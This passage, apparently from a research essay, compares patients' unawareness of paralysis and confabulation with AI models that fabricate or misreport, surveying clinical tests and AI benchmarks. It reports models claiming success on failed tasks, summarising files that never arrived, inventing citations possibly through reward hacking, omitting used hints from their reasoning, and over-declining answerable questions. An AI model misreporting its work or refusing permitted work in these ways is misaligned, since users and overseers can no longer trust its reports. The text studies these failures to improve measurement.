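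The effect of video replay does not always last, either. Kim and colleagues list a 2024 case in which a patient's awareness improved dramatically after video feedback but later disappeared again. Gainotti adds that the discovery distressed the patient so much that he eventually tried to avoid further sessions, which fits the view that motivation helps to maintain denial. A clinician therefore has to consider how a patient will cope with the knowledge, a problem with no clear equivalent when an engineer corrects a model's report.

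### A treatment for confabulation

The best evidence on reducing confabulation comes from a somewhat larger trial, *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017), which studied 20 patients who had been confabulating for at least three months. All acted on their false memories. Those who could walk tried to leave for work, and some who were paralysed tried to get up and do housework.

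Ten patients had nine treatment sessions over three weeks. In each session, a patient studied 12 items, such as words, news stories and photographs from their own life, and tried to recall them immediately and again after ten minutes. The therapist then pointed out every error and showed the original item again so that the patient had no reason to doubt the correction. Patients were also told that "not answering is better than guessing". The other ten patients waited three weeks without treatment.

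Both groups took the same memory tests at the start and end of the three weeks. They received no feedback on these tests, and none of the items had been used in the treatment sessions. The table shows the average number of responses of each kind.

| | Treated: before | Treated: after | Waiting: before | Waiting: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
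| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

The treated patients got almost twice as many questions right as before and left slightly fewer unanswered, so they did not improve simply by answering fewer questions. Five of the waiting patients later had the treatment, and their average fell to 11.0 confabulations. The other five left hospital before they could complete it.

Relatives and therapists also reported changes outside the tests. Nine of the ten treated patients stopped acting on confabulations, while all ten in the waiting group continued. The treatment did not restore memory in general. On a standard word-learning test, the 15 patients who eventually received the treatment recalled about as many words as before, but added far fewer wrong ones.

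The effects are large, and the waiting group makes spontaneous recovery an unlikely explanation. But the trial was not randomised. Triviño and colleagues assigned patients in sequence at first and later according to where they lived. The therapist knew who had received treatment, and the waiting group had no comparable attention from a therapist. A trial that gave the comparison group equally frequent memory practice without corrections would show whether the corrections mattered.

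How long the effect lasts is much less certain, because only five treated patients had follow-up tests. Three averaged 14.7 confabulations after three months, though their counts varied widely. One had none after nine months, and another had six after 18 months. Triviño and colleagues report that the effect persisted beyond 18 months, but they followed only one patient for that long.

They argue that three weeks is too short to rebuild processes that an injury has destroyed. On their account, the patients could still check their memories, but nothing prompted them to, because false memories came to mind without any sense of doubt. The treatment may have taught them to check. This is a reasonable interpretation of such rapid improvement, although the trial did not measure checking.

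### Why a model's own output did not help

Izawa and colleagues tried something comparable to video replay. They showed each model an answer it had written to an ordinary question and then asked it again about its condition. The models did no better than before.

LM's video clearly showed paralysis, but the models' answers contained hardly any evidence of quantization. Even a trained probe identified the version that had written them less than 40% of the time. Similarly, a patient who watched a video of herself reading a newspaper would not discover that her legs were paralysed. These results therefore do not show that patients can learn from observing themselves and models cannot.

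Izawa and colleagues trained the 16-bit models to match answers to the versions that had written them. When the models saw one answer at a time, accuracy rose only from 33% to about 38%. It rose to about 60% when they saw answers from all three versions side by side. In that setting, they identified the 4-bit answer more than 85% of the time but still confused the 8-bit and 16-bit answers. The models could therefore detect severe damage in the text, but only when they had undamaged answers to compare it with.

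The patients in Triviño and colleagues' trial could make such a comparison because they saw each original item next to their mistake. The models in the self-observation test had no better answer to compare with their own and no indication of what was wrong. Models can sometimes use their earlier output when it contains relevant evidence. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, rejected Wu's false claims about its preferences much more reliably when its first reply had included reasons.

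A closer equivalent to LM's video would be to show a model its claim that all the tests had passed, alongside a log in which the test program crashed. If the model corrected the claim, that would show it could use the evidence when given it. Unlike LM, the model would not carry the correction into its next conversation unless someone stored it or trained the model on it.

### Three places where information can stop

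A false report can mean that no signal of the problem exists, that a signal exists but nothing uses it, or that a signal affects behaviour without reaching the report. These three cases need different remedies.

Making the reporting component more candid will not help when there is no signal of the deficit. An agent that has read one section of a contract cannot disclose a conflict with a section it has never seen, and a single answer from an 8-bit model gives almost no indication of the precision of its weights. Training a model to admit a problem it cannot detect may only teach it to raise false alarms. The remedy is to create a signal, for example by having software check that a file arrived or having one agent read both sections. Whoever installs a quantized model already knows its precision and could state it in the model's instructions.

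When a signal exists but nothing uses it, like the differences Izawa and colleagues found in the activations, engineers have to connect it to something. Training can connect it to the model's answers, as the adapter did, or a probe can raise an alarm without relying on the model's report. Both methods need testing on kinds of failure that were absent from training, because the adapter scored perfectly on one compression method but failed on others. Triviño and colleagues' patients may similarly have had a working ability to check their memories that they did not use.

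The five patients who gripped objects near the middle may have been guided by a signal that they did not report. The same may be true of models that use a hint to answer a question but leave it out of their written reasoning. An agent might also find that a file is missing, work around the problem, and never mention it. In such a case the system already has the information it needs, so another detector would add little. Developers can instead instruct the model to disclose such problems or, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, reward it for admitting failure. They can also compare the report with what the agent did.

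A probe alone cannot tell these situations apart. If a model describes an X-ray it never received, a researcher could first use a probe to test whether the model's activations differ with and without an X-ray. If the probe finds no difference, there may be no signal, although a simple probe can miss one that a more complex method would find. If it finds a difference, the researcher can alter that part of the activations and see whether the model behaves differently, for example by asking for the file or choosing a more cautious diagnosis. If nothing changes, the model is probably not using the signal, or the researcher has altered the wrong part. If the model asks for the file but still reports clear lungs, the information has affected its behavior without reaching its report.

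## Clinical tests of awareness and their counterparts for AI models

Doctors at the bedside usually can't examine the activity in a patient's brain, so they measure awareness by asking patients what they can do and comparing the answers with what the patients actually do. Researchers can use similar tests on any AI model that answers questions, even if its developer doesn't let them examine its activations. They have tried some of these tests on models and have only proposed others.

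### The four-point interview

The best-known measure of unawareness of paralysis is a short interview that the neuropsychologist Edoardo Bisiach and his colleagues published in 1986. As Beccherle and colleagues describe it, the examiner first asks a general question about the patient's complaints, then asks about the strength of the limbs, and finally demonstrates the paralysis with a routine neurological test. Patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis in reply to the general question, 1 if they report it only when asked about their limbs, 2 if they acknowledge it only after the demonstration, and 3 if they never acknowledge it.

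The interview showed that unawareness comes in degrees, but low scores can mislead. Patients in severe pain may mention the pain first and score 1, even though they are fully aware that they are paralysed. Others say that an arm is weak but blame arthrosis or an old operation, and some researchers give them 1.5.

A tester could interview an AI agent in the same way. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a contract, but the upload fails and the agent writes a summary anyway. The tester asks whether there were any problems, then whether the contract arrived, and finally shows the agent the error in the upload log. The table illustrates this with invented results for 100 runs of two agents.

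| Score | When the agent says that the file is missing | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In its first reply, or when asked about problems in general | 55 | 70 |
| 1 | When asked whether the contract arrived | 25 | 5 |
| 2 | After seeing the log | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | Never | 5 | 15 |

The average score for agent A is

(25 × 1 + 15 × 2 + 5 × 3) / 100 = 0.70,

and agent B has the same average. But agent B volunteers the problem more often, and it also sticks to its story after seeing the log three times as often. Anyone choosing between them would need all four counts.

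The share of runs that count as "unaware" also depends on the cutoff score. For agent A it is 45% if every score above 0 counts, 20% if only 2 and 3 count, and 5% if only 3 counts. Rates in clinical studies depend on the cutoff too. According to *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, published rates of unawareness after right-hemisphere damage range from 13% to 58%, but only from 10% to about 32% in studies that treat a score of 1 as aware.

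Missing-input tests have mostly recorded only a model's first reply, so they don't distinguish an agent that would report the problem when asked from one that never would. The rest of the interview is still a proposal. It would need comparison runs in which the file did arrive, because an agent that agrees with any suggestion might report a missing file whenever asked. Unlike clinicians, testers could put each question to a fresh copy of the conversation, so that one question could not give away the answer to the next.

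### Discrepancy scores

The Visual-Analogue Test for Anosognosia for motor impairment (VATA-M) compares a patient's opinion with someone else's. Sergio Della Sala and his colleagues introduced it in *Vata-m* (2009). The examiner shows drawings of 12 everyday actions, of which eight need both hands and four need both feet. Patients rate their difficulty with each action from 0 (no problem) to 3 (a serious problem), and those who cannot speak can point to the scale. A carer, such as a relative or therapist, rates the patient in the same way. The discrepancy score is

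D = total of the carer's ratings − total of the patient's ratings.

Suppose a carer rates a patient 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 3, 2 and 3 on the eight two-handed tasks, and the patient's own ratings are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0 and 1. The totals are 21 and 6, so D is 15. In the original paper, a D of up to 3.7 on these eight tasks counts as aware, 3.8 to 8 as mild unawareness, 8.1 to 16 as moderate, and anything higher as severe, so this patient's unawareness is moderate.

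Two carers who rated the same patient differed by 1.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The lowest cut-off is about two standard deviations above that average, so a patient counts as unaware only if they disagree with a carer more than carers usually disagree with each other.

Later papers use other cut-offs. *Is This Within Reach?* counts any score above 3 on the arm tasks as unaware, while Pacella, Scandola and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal judgments of actions following unilateral brain damage*, give a cut-off of 6.2 alongside their patients' arm scores. The original 3.8, which Beccherle and colleagues also give, is the one to use. Using "above 3" instead rarely changes the result. With one carer, D is a whole number, and both rules treat 3 as aware and 4 as unaware. They disagree only about 3.5, which can occur when researchers average two carers' ratings. A cut-off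 of 6.2 would count patients who score 4, 5 or 6 as aware. It is close to 6.3, the original cut-off for the full 12-question test, which is too high for the arm tasks alone.

The VATA-M also includes four control questions with obvious answers. Nearly everyone should report little difficulty drinking from a glass and great difficulty jumping over a lorry. Without these questions, a patient who had misunderstood the scale and answered "no problem" every time would look severely unaware. Five of the 68 patients in the original study failed at least one control question, and one carer failed two. *Assessing Anosognosia in Apraxia of Common Tool-Use With the VATA-NAT* (Buchmann, Jung and colleagues, 2018) describes a related test in which seven of 58 patients gave the wrong answer about the lorry.

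Researchers have tried the counterpart for models many times. They ask a model how likely it is to succeed, then replace the carer's opinion with a test of whether it did:

overconfidence = average predicted chance of success − actual success rate.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a study by Anthropic, found that large models could judge well how likely they were to answer multiple-choice questions correctly, if the questions were in the right format. Results on practical tasks have been worse. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three companies to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could do than for tasks they could not.

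In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), models attempted 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent running on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it worked. The last column of the table divides the gap between the estimated and actual success rates by the largest gap possible, which is 100% minus the actual success rate.

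| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Gap | Share of largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 38 points | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 55 points | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 34 points | 47% |

The last column matters because a discrepancy score can't exceed the size of the deficit. If a carer's ratings add up to 7, a patient who reports no difficulty scores 7, which counts as mild even though the patient has missed the whole deficit. Similarly, a model that succeeds 95% of the time can overestimate its success rate by at most five percentage points, even if it never predicts a failure. A smaller gap between predicted and actual success may therefore mean only that a model has become more capable.

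Newer models still show large gaps between their self-assessments and their actual performance. *AgentTime* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores on programming projects by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success on command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone, and their predictions differed from their actual success rates by 13 to 41 points. The models predicted lower success on the harder of two benchmarks, but their actual success rates fell by more than their predictions did.

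The wording of the question also matters. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks and found that asking them how much effort a task would take gave less overoptimistic estimates than asking how confident they were. On the VATA-M, patients likewise answer questions about difficulty.

Control questions would help here too, though this use is only a proposal. Before starting the software tasks, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average. If it also gave 99% for a plainly impossible task, such as repairing a program that does not exist, the estimate would be little evidence of how it assesses its own ability.

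An accurate total can also hide bad judgements about individual tasks. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to attempt a problem or pass it to a stronger system. One trained model chose to attempt 82.4% of a set of maths problems and could solve 81.8% of them. Although these totals nearly match, only 79.0% of its decisions were right, so it would have done slightly better by attempting everything. A training method that directly rewarded correct decisions raised the figure to 87.8%. The VATA-M has the same weakness, because a patient who overrates their ability on half of the tasks and underrates it on the other half can score zero.

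### Asking for an attempt

In a confrontation test, the examiner asks patients who deny being paralysed to attempt a movement. Beccherle and colleagues describe a version from 1996 in which the examiner asks patients to touch the examiner's hand with their left hand, then asks whether they have done it. Some patients then realise that they cannot. Others know in general terms that they have had a stroke and that strokes can cause paralysis, but still maintain after failing that they can move.

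Attempting a task may not make patients more accurate about their own abilities. Buchmann and colleagues studied people who had trouble using familiar tools after a stroke. Among 15 with left-hemisphere damage, one (7%) was unaware of the problem before a practical test and three (20%) were unaware afterwards, a rise that may be due to chance. The experimenter rated each patient only once, after the practical test, while the patients rated themselves twice, 16 days apart on average. A patient whose skills had improved in the meantime could therefore seem to have become less aware when they had not.

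Researchers have tried a counterpart with models by asking for estimates before, during and after a task, with conflicting results. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software problems and asked them after every step how likely they were to succeed. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made after reviewing a finished solution separated successes from failures slightly less well than estimates made beforehand, although the differences were within the margin of error. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success before the work began because it had spotted a technical detail that was hard to get right. An agent that reviewed the finished code found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the code failed.

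By contrast, all eight recent models tested in *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) judged the outcome more accurately after attempting a task than they had predicted it beforehand. The models, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each directed a simulated person through 100 household tasks. The software sometimes made an action fail or made the person drop an object. Even after the attempt, the models still tended to overestimate what they had completed.

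The difference is likely due to how visible the failures were. In the household tasks, the models received a new image and a written record of nearby objects after each action. A coding mistake may not show until someone runs the right test, and the agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study could not run tests. Without them, code that looks reasonable can raise confidence even when it is wrong. Confrontation works in the clinic because anyone can see that the arm has not moved, so a fair counterpart for AI has to show the model an equally clear failure.

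A model can misreport what happened even when the evidence is clear. In one household task, the simulated person dropped a piece of bread. The model inferred from the person's empty hand that they had eaten it, and reported progress. The bread was in plain view on the floor, and the person was as hungry as before.

Kaddour and colleagues also tried asking reviewers to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success. One reviewer had given a small addition to a library's website an 85% chance of working. A reviewer told to find problems noticed that another part of the program would discard the new information, and estimated 25%. The addition did fail. Across all the tasks, this instruction reduced overconfidence, but GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates almost as much for working solutions (11 points) as for faulty ones (12 points), so subtracting a fixed number from every estimate would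 have worked as well. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further for faulty solutions, which suggests that they had found real faults, but the study was too small to be sure.

### First-person and third-person questions

Some examiners ask about the same disability from different points of view. They may ask patients whether they can tie a knot, and then how well the examiner could tie one if he were in their present state. In a questionnaire from 2000, the examiner tells the patient that doctors have found some paralysis in the patient's arm, and asks whether the patient agrees. An outside view may help patients recognize a disability, as it may have helped LM when she watched her video, but a patient may also agree with the doctors out of politeness.

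Beccherle and colleagues describe a 2018 test that avoids that problem by separating general knowledge from knowledge of oneself. Patients saw pairs of everyday tasks, one requiring one hand and the other requiring two, such as combing your hair and folding a sheet of paper. They judged the difficulty of the tasks as accurately as healthy people did. But when asked which task they would find easier in their present condition, 31% of the 73 patients gave distorted answers, so knowing that a task takes two hands did not ensure that they applied this to themselves.

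The closest experiment with AI models compares how a model reviews its own work and another model's. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 points higher than those of other models, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own. Both preferences were partly justified, because GPT's solutions worked more often. The reviewers were overconfident about every model's work, so bias towards their own cannot be the main cause of the overconfidence.

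That experiment changes whose work the model reviews, whereas the clinical question keeps the disability the same and changes only the point of view. A proposed test that is closer to the clinical question would show a model one transcript of a failed task, presented either as its own work or as another assistant's, and ask whether the task had succeeded. A second proposed test would adapt the two-part design from 2018. It would ask what an assistant needs to interpret an X-ray, and then whether the model has everything it needs to interpret a particular one. A model that answered the first question correctly and the second wrongly would have the general knowledge but not apply it to its own situation.

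### Questions that have no answer

The Confabulation Battery has 165 questions, 15 in each of 11 areas, including personal memories, general knowledge, plans, and the current time and place. Two of the areas contain only questions that a healthy person would answer with "I don't know". The examiner marks each answer as correct, wrong, a confabulation or "I don't know". Researchers can compare the areas to see whether someone confabulates about everything or only about their own life, as patient TA did. Using the unanswerable questions, researchers found that confabulating patients usually admit ignorance where healthy people would.

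The battery can miss the most serious cases. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes a man with Alzheimer's disease who was certain that his sister was stealing from his house. He had also told doctors that his wife gave him sleeping pills every night so that she could see a lover. He responded correctly to all 165 questions in the battery, including the 30 that have no answer. The battery detects only provoked confabulations, and his were mostly spontaneous. El Haj, Colombel and colleagues (2020) report in *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* that researchers have studied spontaneous confabulations by asking nurses and doctors to rate what patients say on the ward.

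For models, researchers have built many abstention tests, which measure whether a model declines questions it cannot properly answer. One of them, AbstentionBench, combines 20 datasets. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists missing context, outdated information and false premises among the reasons that some of the benchmark's questions are unanswerable. The benchmark also includes answerable questions so that a model cannot do well by declining everything. In the sample of 8,220 questions used by *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), a model that always declined would have been right 44.7% of the time. GPT-5 showed only a small improvement over o3 on AbstentionBench.

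*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses a tighter design. Each multiple-choice question about Arctic science appears in two versions, one with the correct answer and one with another wrong answer in its place. The model can decline to answer either version. Declining when the correct answer is present is a false abstention, and choosing any answer when it is missing is a false commitment. The question is the same in both versions, so its topic and difficulty do not indicate which version the model has been given.

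*EarthRecord* (2026), a test based on four decades of satellite images, shows why both errors matter. Twelve of its questions cannot be answered from the evidence, and each model tried them three times. Ten models recognised this in at least 30 of the 36 runs, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only five. Other models were too cautious. All the image-recognition questions had answers, but GPT-6 Astra reported insufficient evidence in 38.8% of its runs on them, mostly without looking at an image. It declined 25 of these questions every time, although Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. A test with only unanswerable questions would have missed this excessive caution.

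None of these tests covers what the man with Alzheimer's disease did. An agent that declines every unanswerable question may still falsely claim in a report, unprompted, that it checked the figures twice. The counterpart to the ratings by ward staff is to compare the claims in an agent's ordinary reports with its tool log. A battery for agents could also include questions about the current session, such as which files the agent opened or how many tests it ran. This is only a proposal, but it would take little work because the log supplies the answers.

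### Asking the same question again

Clinicians repeat tests partly because a patient's awareness can fluctuate, so a single interview may be unrepresentative. Ratings on the VATA-M are fairly stable. When 49 patients took it again one to three days later, their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

With language models, repetition can itself be the test. If a model does not know something and makes up an answer, it may make up a different one next time. In 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* turned this idea into a measurement. The software asks a model the same question several times and groups answers that mean the same thing. As *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the method, two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If p(k) is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

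H = −Σ p(k) log p(k).

As an example, suppose that someone asks a model ten times where a little-known painter was born. Six answers say Lyon, three say Nice and one says Paris. "Lyon" and "the city of Lyon" fall into the same group, so differences in wording do not count. Using natural logarithms,

H = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

If all ten answers are Lyon, they form a single group with a share of 1, and H is 0. A high value is a warning that the model may be making up its answer.

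The method works quite well for errors that vary from one answer to the next. In a maths test by Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, semantic entropy from five answers scored 0.75 at predicting which problems a model could solve, where 1 is perfect. A model trained to judge its own ability scored 0.80.

But H measures only how much the answers differ from one another. If the painter was born in Marseille but every answer is Lyon, H is still 0. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so a consistent fabrication gets the same score as a consistently stated fact. According to *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), the 2024 paper treated confident errors as a separate problem.

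Later studies found that such errors are common. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reported that about 12% of the false answers from one small Llama model were identical in all ten runs. *Semantic Energy* (2025) found that in some datasets, when a model's answers to a question all had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time. *HACK* (2025) found more of these confident errors at a lower temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable words.

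Not every confident-looking error would survive repetition. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* examined nine models at the point where each settled on a wrong answer. In 16% to 47% of cases, the model still gave the right answer a probability of at least 20%. If each new attempt has a 20% chance of giving the right answer, ten attempts will include it at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

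Rewording a question can expose further errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* calls a question a "semantic illusion" if a model gets it wrong as originally worded but right in at least one rewording, and a confabulation if the model gets it wrong in every wording. The classification depends on how many rewordings the tester tries, since 50 are more likely than five to include one that the model answers correctly.

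Repeating a question can expose fabrications that vary, but it misses those that stay the same. When Gemini 3 Pro invented diagnoses for images that did not exist, the diagnoses varied from run to run, so semantic entropy would have been high. A model that reported a normal chest X-ray every time would have an entropy of zero, even though it was also fabricating. Patients can be just as consistent, and one who says every morning that a court is waiting for her is no more likely to be right because she repeats it. To catch consistent fabrications, the tester needs evidence from outside the model, such as a record of whether the image arrived.

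### Lessons about measurement

Beccherle and colleagues report that estimates of unawareness of paralysis after right-hemisphere damage range from 15% to 54.1%, depending on the method. Even within one group of patients, the result can depend on the questions asked. *Vata-m* cites a study in which about 29% of patients with right-hemisphere damage were unaware when interviewed about their general difficulties, but many more overrated themselves when asked about specific tasks. Estimates also depend on when patients are tested, because many recover awareness within weeks.

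Fabrication rates for models also depend on the method, so a comparison between two models is informative only if researchers use the same test, settings and grader for both. Researchers can also publish the full replies so that others can apply a stricter threshold later. The VATA-M's method of setting a cut-off would be useful too. For example, if two graders marking the same replies differ by four percentage points, a three-point difference between two models is no reason to choose one over the other.

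The choice of method also affected which patients researchers could study, because people who cannot follow an interview are left out of the results. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* describes a study that used two methods to assess 42 patients with left-hemisphere damage. The spoken interview excluded 22 of them, and 10% of the rest were classed as unaware of their motor deficits. The VATA-M excluded only 12, and 40% of the rest were classed as unaware.

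That is two of 20 patients and 12 of 30. If the 20 were among the 30, the ten whom only the VATA-M could assess might account for the whole increase. The pictures may therefore have helped mainly by letting more people take part, although the VATA-M's specific questions may also have been more sensitive.

This weakens the evidence that unawareness is much rarer after left-hemisphere damage. In the original VATA-M study, 12 of 30 patients with left-sided damage were unaware, compared with 14 of 33 with right-sided damage. But most of these patients were two to three months past their strokes, so the difference could still be larger in the first days. Studies that briefly put one hemisphere to sleep with a drug mostly found more unawareness when it was the right hemisphere.

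Researchers who test models also lose cases. A run may crash, a reply may be in the wrong format, or the model may refuse to discuss its own abilities. If these runs are more likely than others to contain fabrications, leaving them out will make the model look better, so researchers should report how many they excluded and why. They should also accept more than one way for a model to admit a problem. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* trained its model to write a fixed phrase when it could not answer, which software could find by exact match. The same software would miss the admission if another model asked the user to send the file again. A button or tool for reporting missing material would be the counterpart of letting patients point to a scale.

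The third lesson is that repeating a test can distort its results. Beccherle and colleagues warn that patients who have the same interview several times may learn the expected answers. A patient who is asked "Can you move your left arm?" every morning may start to say no while still believing they can, and the test will record an improvement that has not happened.

A model keeps no record of an earlier test unless something stores it, but its developer may train it on similar questions or on published copies of the same ones. The model may then get better at answering the test without getting better at detecting a missing file in ordinary work. Developers can guard against this by keeping some questions out of training. *EmbodiedMonitor*, for instance, used only 100 of its 41,321 tasks and reserved the rest, partly for future tests.

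Even genuine feedback can teach a model a general habit of caution. In another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, models received a series of nine offers of programming work. They earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure, and the researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most offers at first but only about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. It had learned to say no more often, as a patient might after several interviews, but had not become better at telling which tasks it could do. To detect this general caution, testers have to include tasks that the model can do and check whether it has started to turn those down too.

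## Where the comparison between patients and models fails

Testers can adapt many clinical methods to AI models, but this does not show that patients and models fail for similar reasons. The case for borrowing from medicine is an argument from analogy, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system, like a brain, has separate parts for supplying information and reporting it.
2. When the system fabricates, the supply has failed.
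3. A monitor that should have caught the failure is missing or broken.
4. The false report is an honest mistake, not an attempt to deceive.
5. So methods that doctors developed for patients should help with models.

The conclusion covers both tests and treatments, but treatments depend more on its premises. A test such as a discrepancy score requires only a claim that someone else can check. Triviño and colleagues' treatment for confabulation also assumed that patients could still check their own memories when prompted. A premise can therefore fail without ruling out every clinical method.

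### Separate parts

The premise about separate parts is true of systems that use tools or teams of agents. The web browser and the language model are different programs, and anyone with access to the code can see the boundary between them.

The division between seeing and reporting is much less clear in a single neural network than in the brain. Neurologists can identify the visual cortex because damage there can blind a person who still speaks normally. But when a developer trains one network on images and text together, nothing in the training requires separate weights for seeing and reporting. Izawa and colleagues found traces of compression in every type of component they examined, but they had compressed the whole model, so the result is little evidence of how functions divide.

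Damaging one part of a model at a time would provide better evidence. Suppose disabling some weights stopped the model from reading X-rays but not from writing fluent reports, and disabling others did the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as evidence that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

One reply is that brains do not divide neatly into parts either. The split-brain patient DDC seemed divided on some tasks and unified on others, and Pacella and colleagues linked unawareness of paralysis to three networks rather than one. Doctors also interviewed patients about their paralysis long before anyone mapped those networks, so an interview can be useful without assuming separate parts. An explanation such as "the part that writes the report never received what the part that sees had found" does assume them, and applying it to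 a single network requires its own evidence.

### A missing file is not a lesion

A failed upload does not damage the model in the way that a stroke destroys brain tissue. If the user attaches the X-ray again, the same model can read it immediately. A closer human equivalent would be a healthy person asked to describe a letter that never arrived, who would normally say that it had not come.

The difference affects the remedy. Doctors cannot replace a patient's visual cortex, so they may have to work on the patient's awareness of the loss. An engineer can use ordinary software to stop any request whose attachment is missing. Training the model to recognise a missing attachment is a less direct way to handle a failed upload, but it is still useful as a backup.

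Sometimes the information was never there to lose. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a model fresh from its initial training on text should fabricate at a rate of at least roughly

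the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Such a model is more like a person who never learned a fact than a patient who has lost a memory.

For testing, though, the cause of missing information may not matter. Neither someone blinded by a stroke nor a healthy person in a dark room can see a doctor's tie, and an examiner can ask either of them to describe it. Some deficits in models also last, since a compressed model stays compressed and a text-only model cannot see any X-ray. The premise is therefore reasonable if "failed" means only that the information did not arrive. But then engineers can learn very little about a missing file from evidence about which brain injuries cause unawareness or how quickly patients recover.

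### Monitoring that models may never have had

Before their strokes, most patients could tell whether they could see or move an arm. A therapist can try to restore that ability or prompt a patient to use what remains of it. If a model never learned to check for missing information, its developer has to build that check from scratch.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers train and score models encourages guessing. They compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so the student does best by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so a model that guesses has an advantage over one that answers "I don't know".

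A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If p is the chance of being right and L is the penalty, then

expected score for answering = p − L(1 − p).

Saying "I don't know" scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if p is greater than L / (1 + L).

GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of the MicroVQA microscope questions correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. To show how much the penalty can matter, the table uses these results to give the model's average score at different penalties if it answered every question.

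| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Score without images | Score with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 1 | Above 50% | −0.12 | 0.23 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −1.25 | −0.54 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −4.62 | −2.85 |

With no penalty, a model that answers as if it had seen the images scores 0.44, while one that reports every image missing scores 0. With a penalty of 1, reporting that the images are missing scores higher than answering without them, and answering still earns points when the images are present. At the two higher penalties, a model that answers everything loses points even with the images, so it would have to answer only the questions it was surest about.

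In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how accuracy scores can discourage developers from adopting a useful check. They gave four leading models 4,326 factual questions. In one condition, each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern.

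Kalai and colleagues also stated the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four would still have scored higher by declining every question. Stating the penalty therefore does not guarantee that a model will decline at the right times, although training with such penalties might work better. Other wording can also affect how models answer. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) found that praising caution reduced confident wrong answers from one open OpenAI model, while praising competence increased them.

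It is harder to show that rewards cause fabrication in the first place. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared versions of three open models saved before and after each stage of post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. On questions about real but obscure publications and court cases, the estimated share of replies with an invented or misused citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after the final stage. Across all questions, asking for citations raised the share from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models.

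The original models seldom cited anything, so their low starting rate of fabrication does not mean they were careful. Only 5.3% of one original model's replies contained a citation, compared with 76.3% for its final version. Contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, fabrication did not rise most steeply on the obscure works, where a model is unlikely to know the right citation but an invented one looks just as good to a grader who does not check. Naboulsi concludes that rewards may be responsible for the rise but that the models could have been following an instruction to cite sources. To settle the matter, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changed with it.

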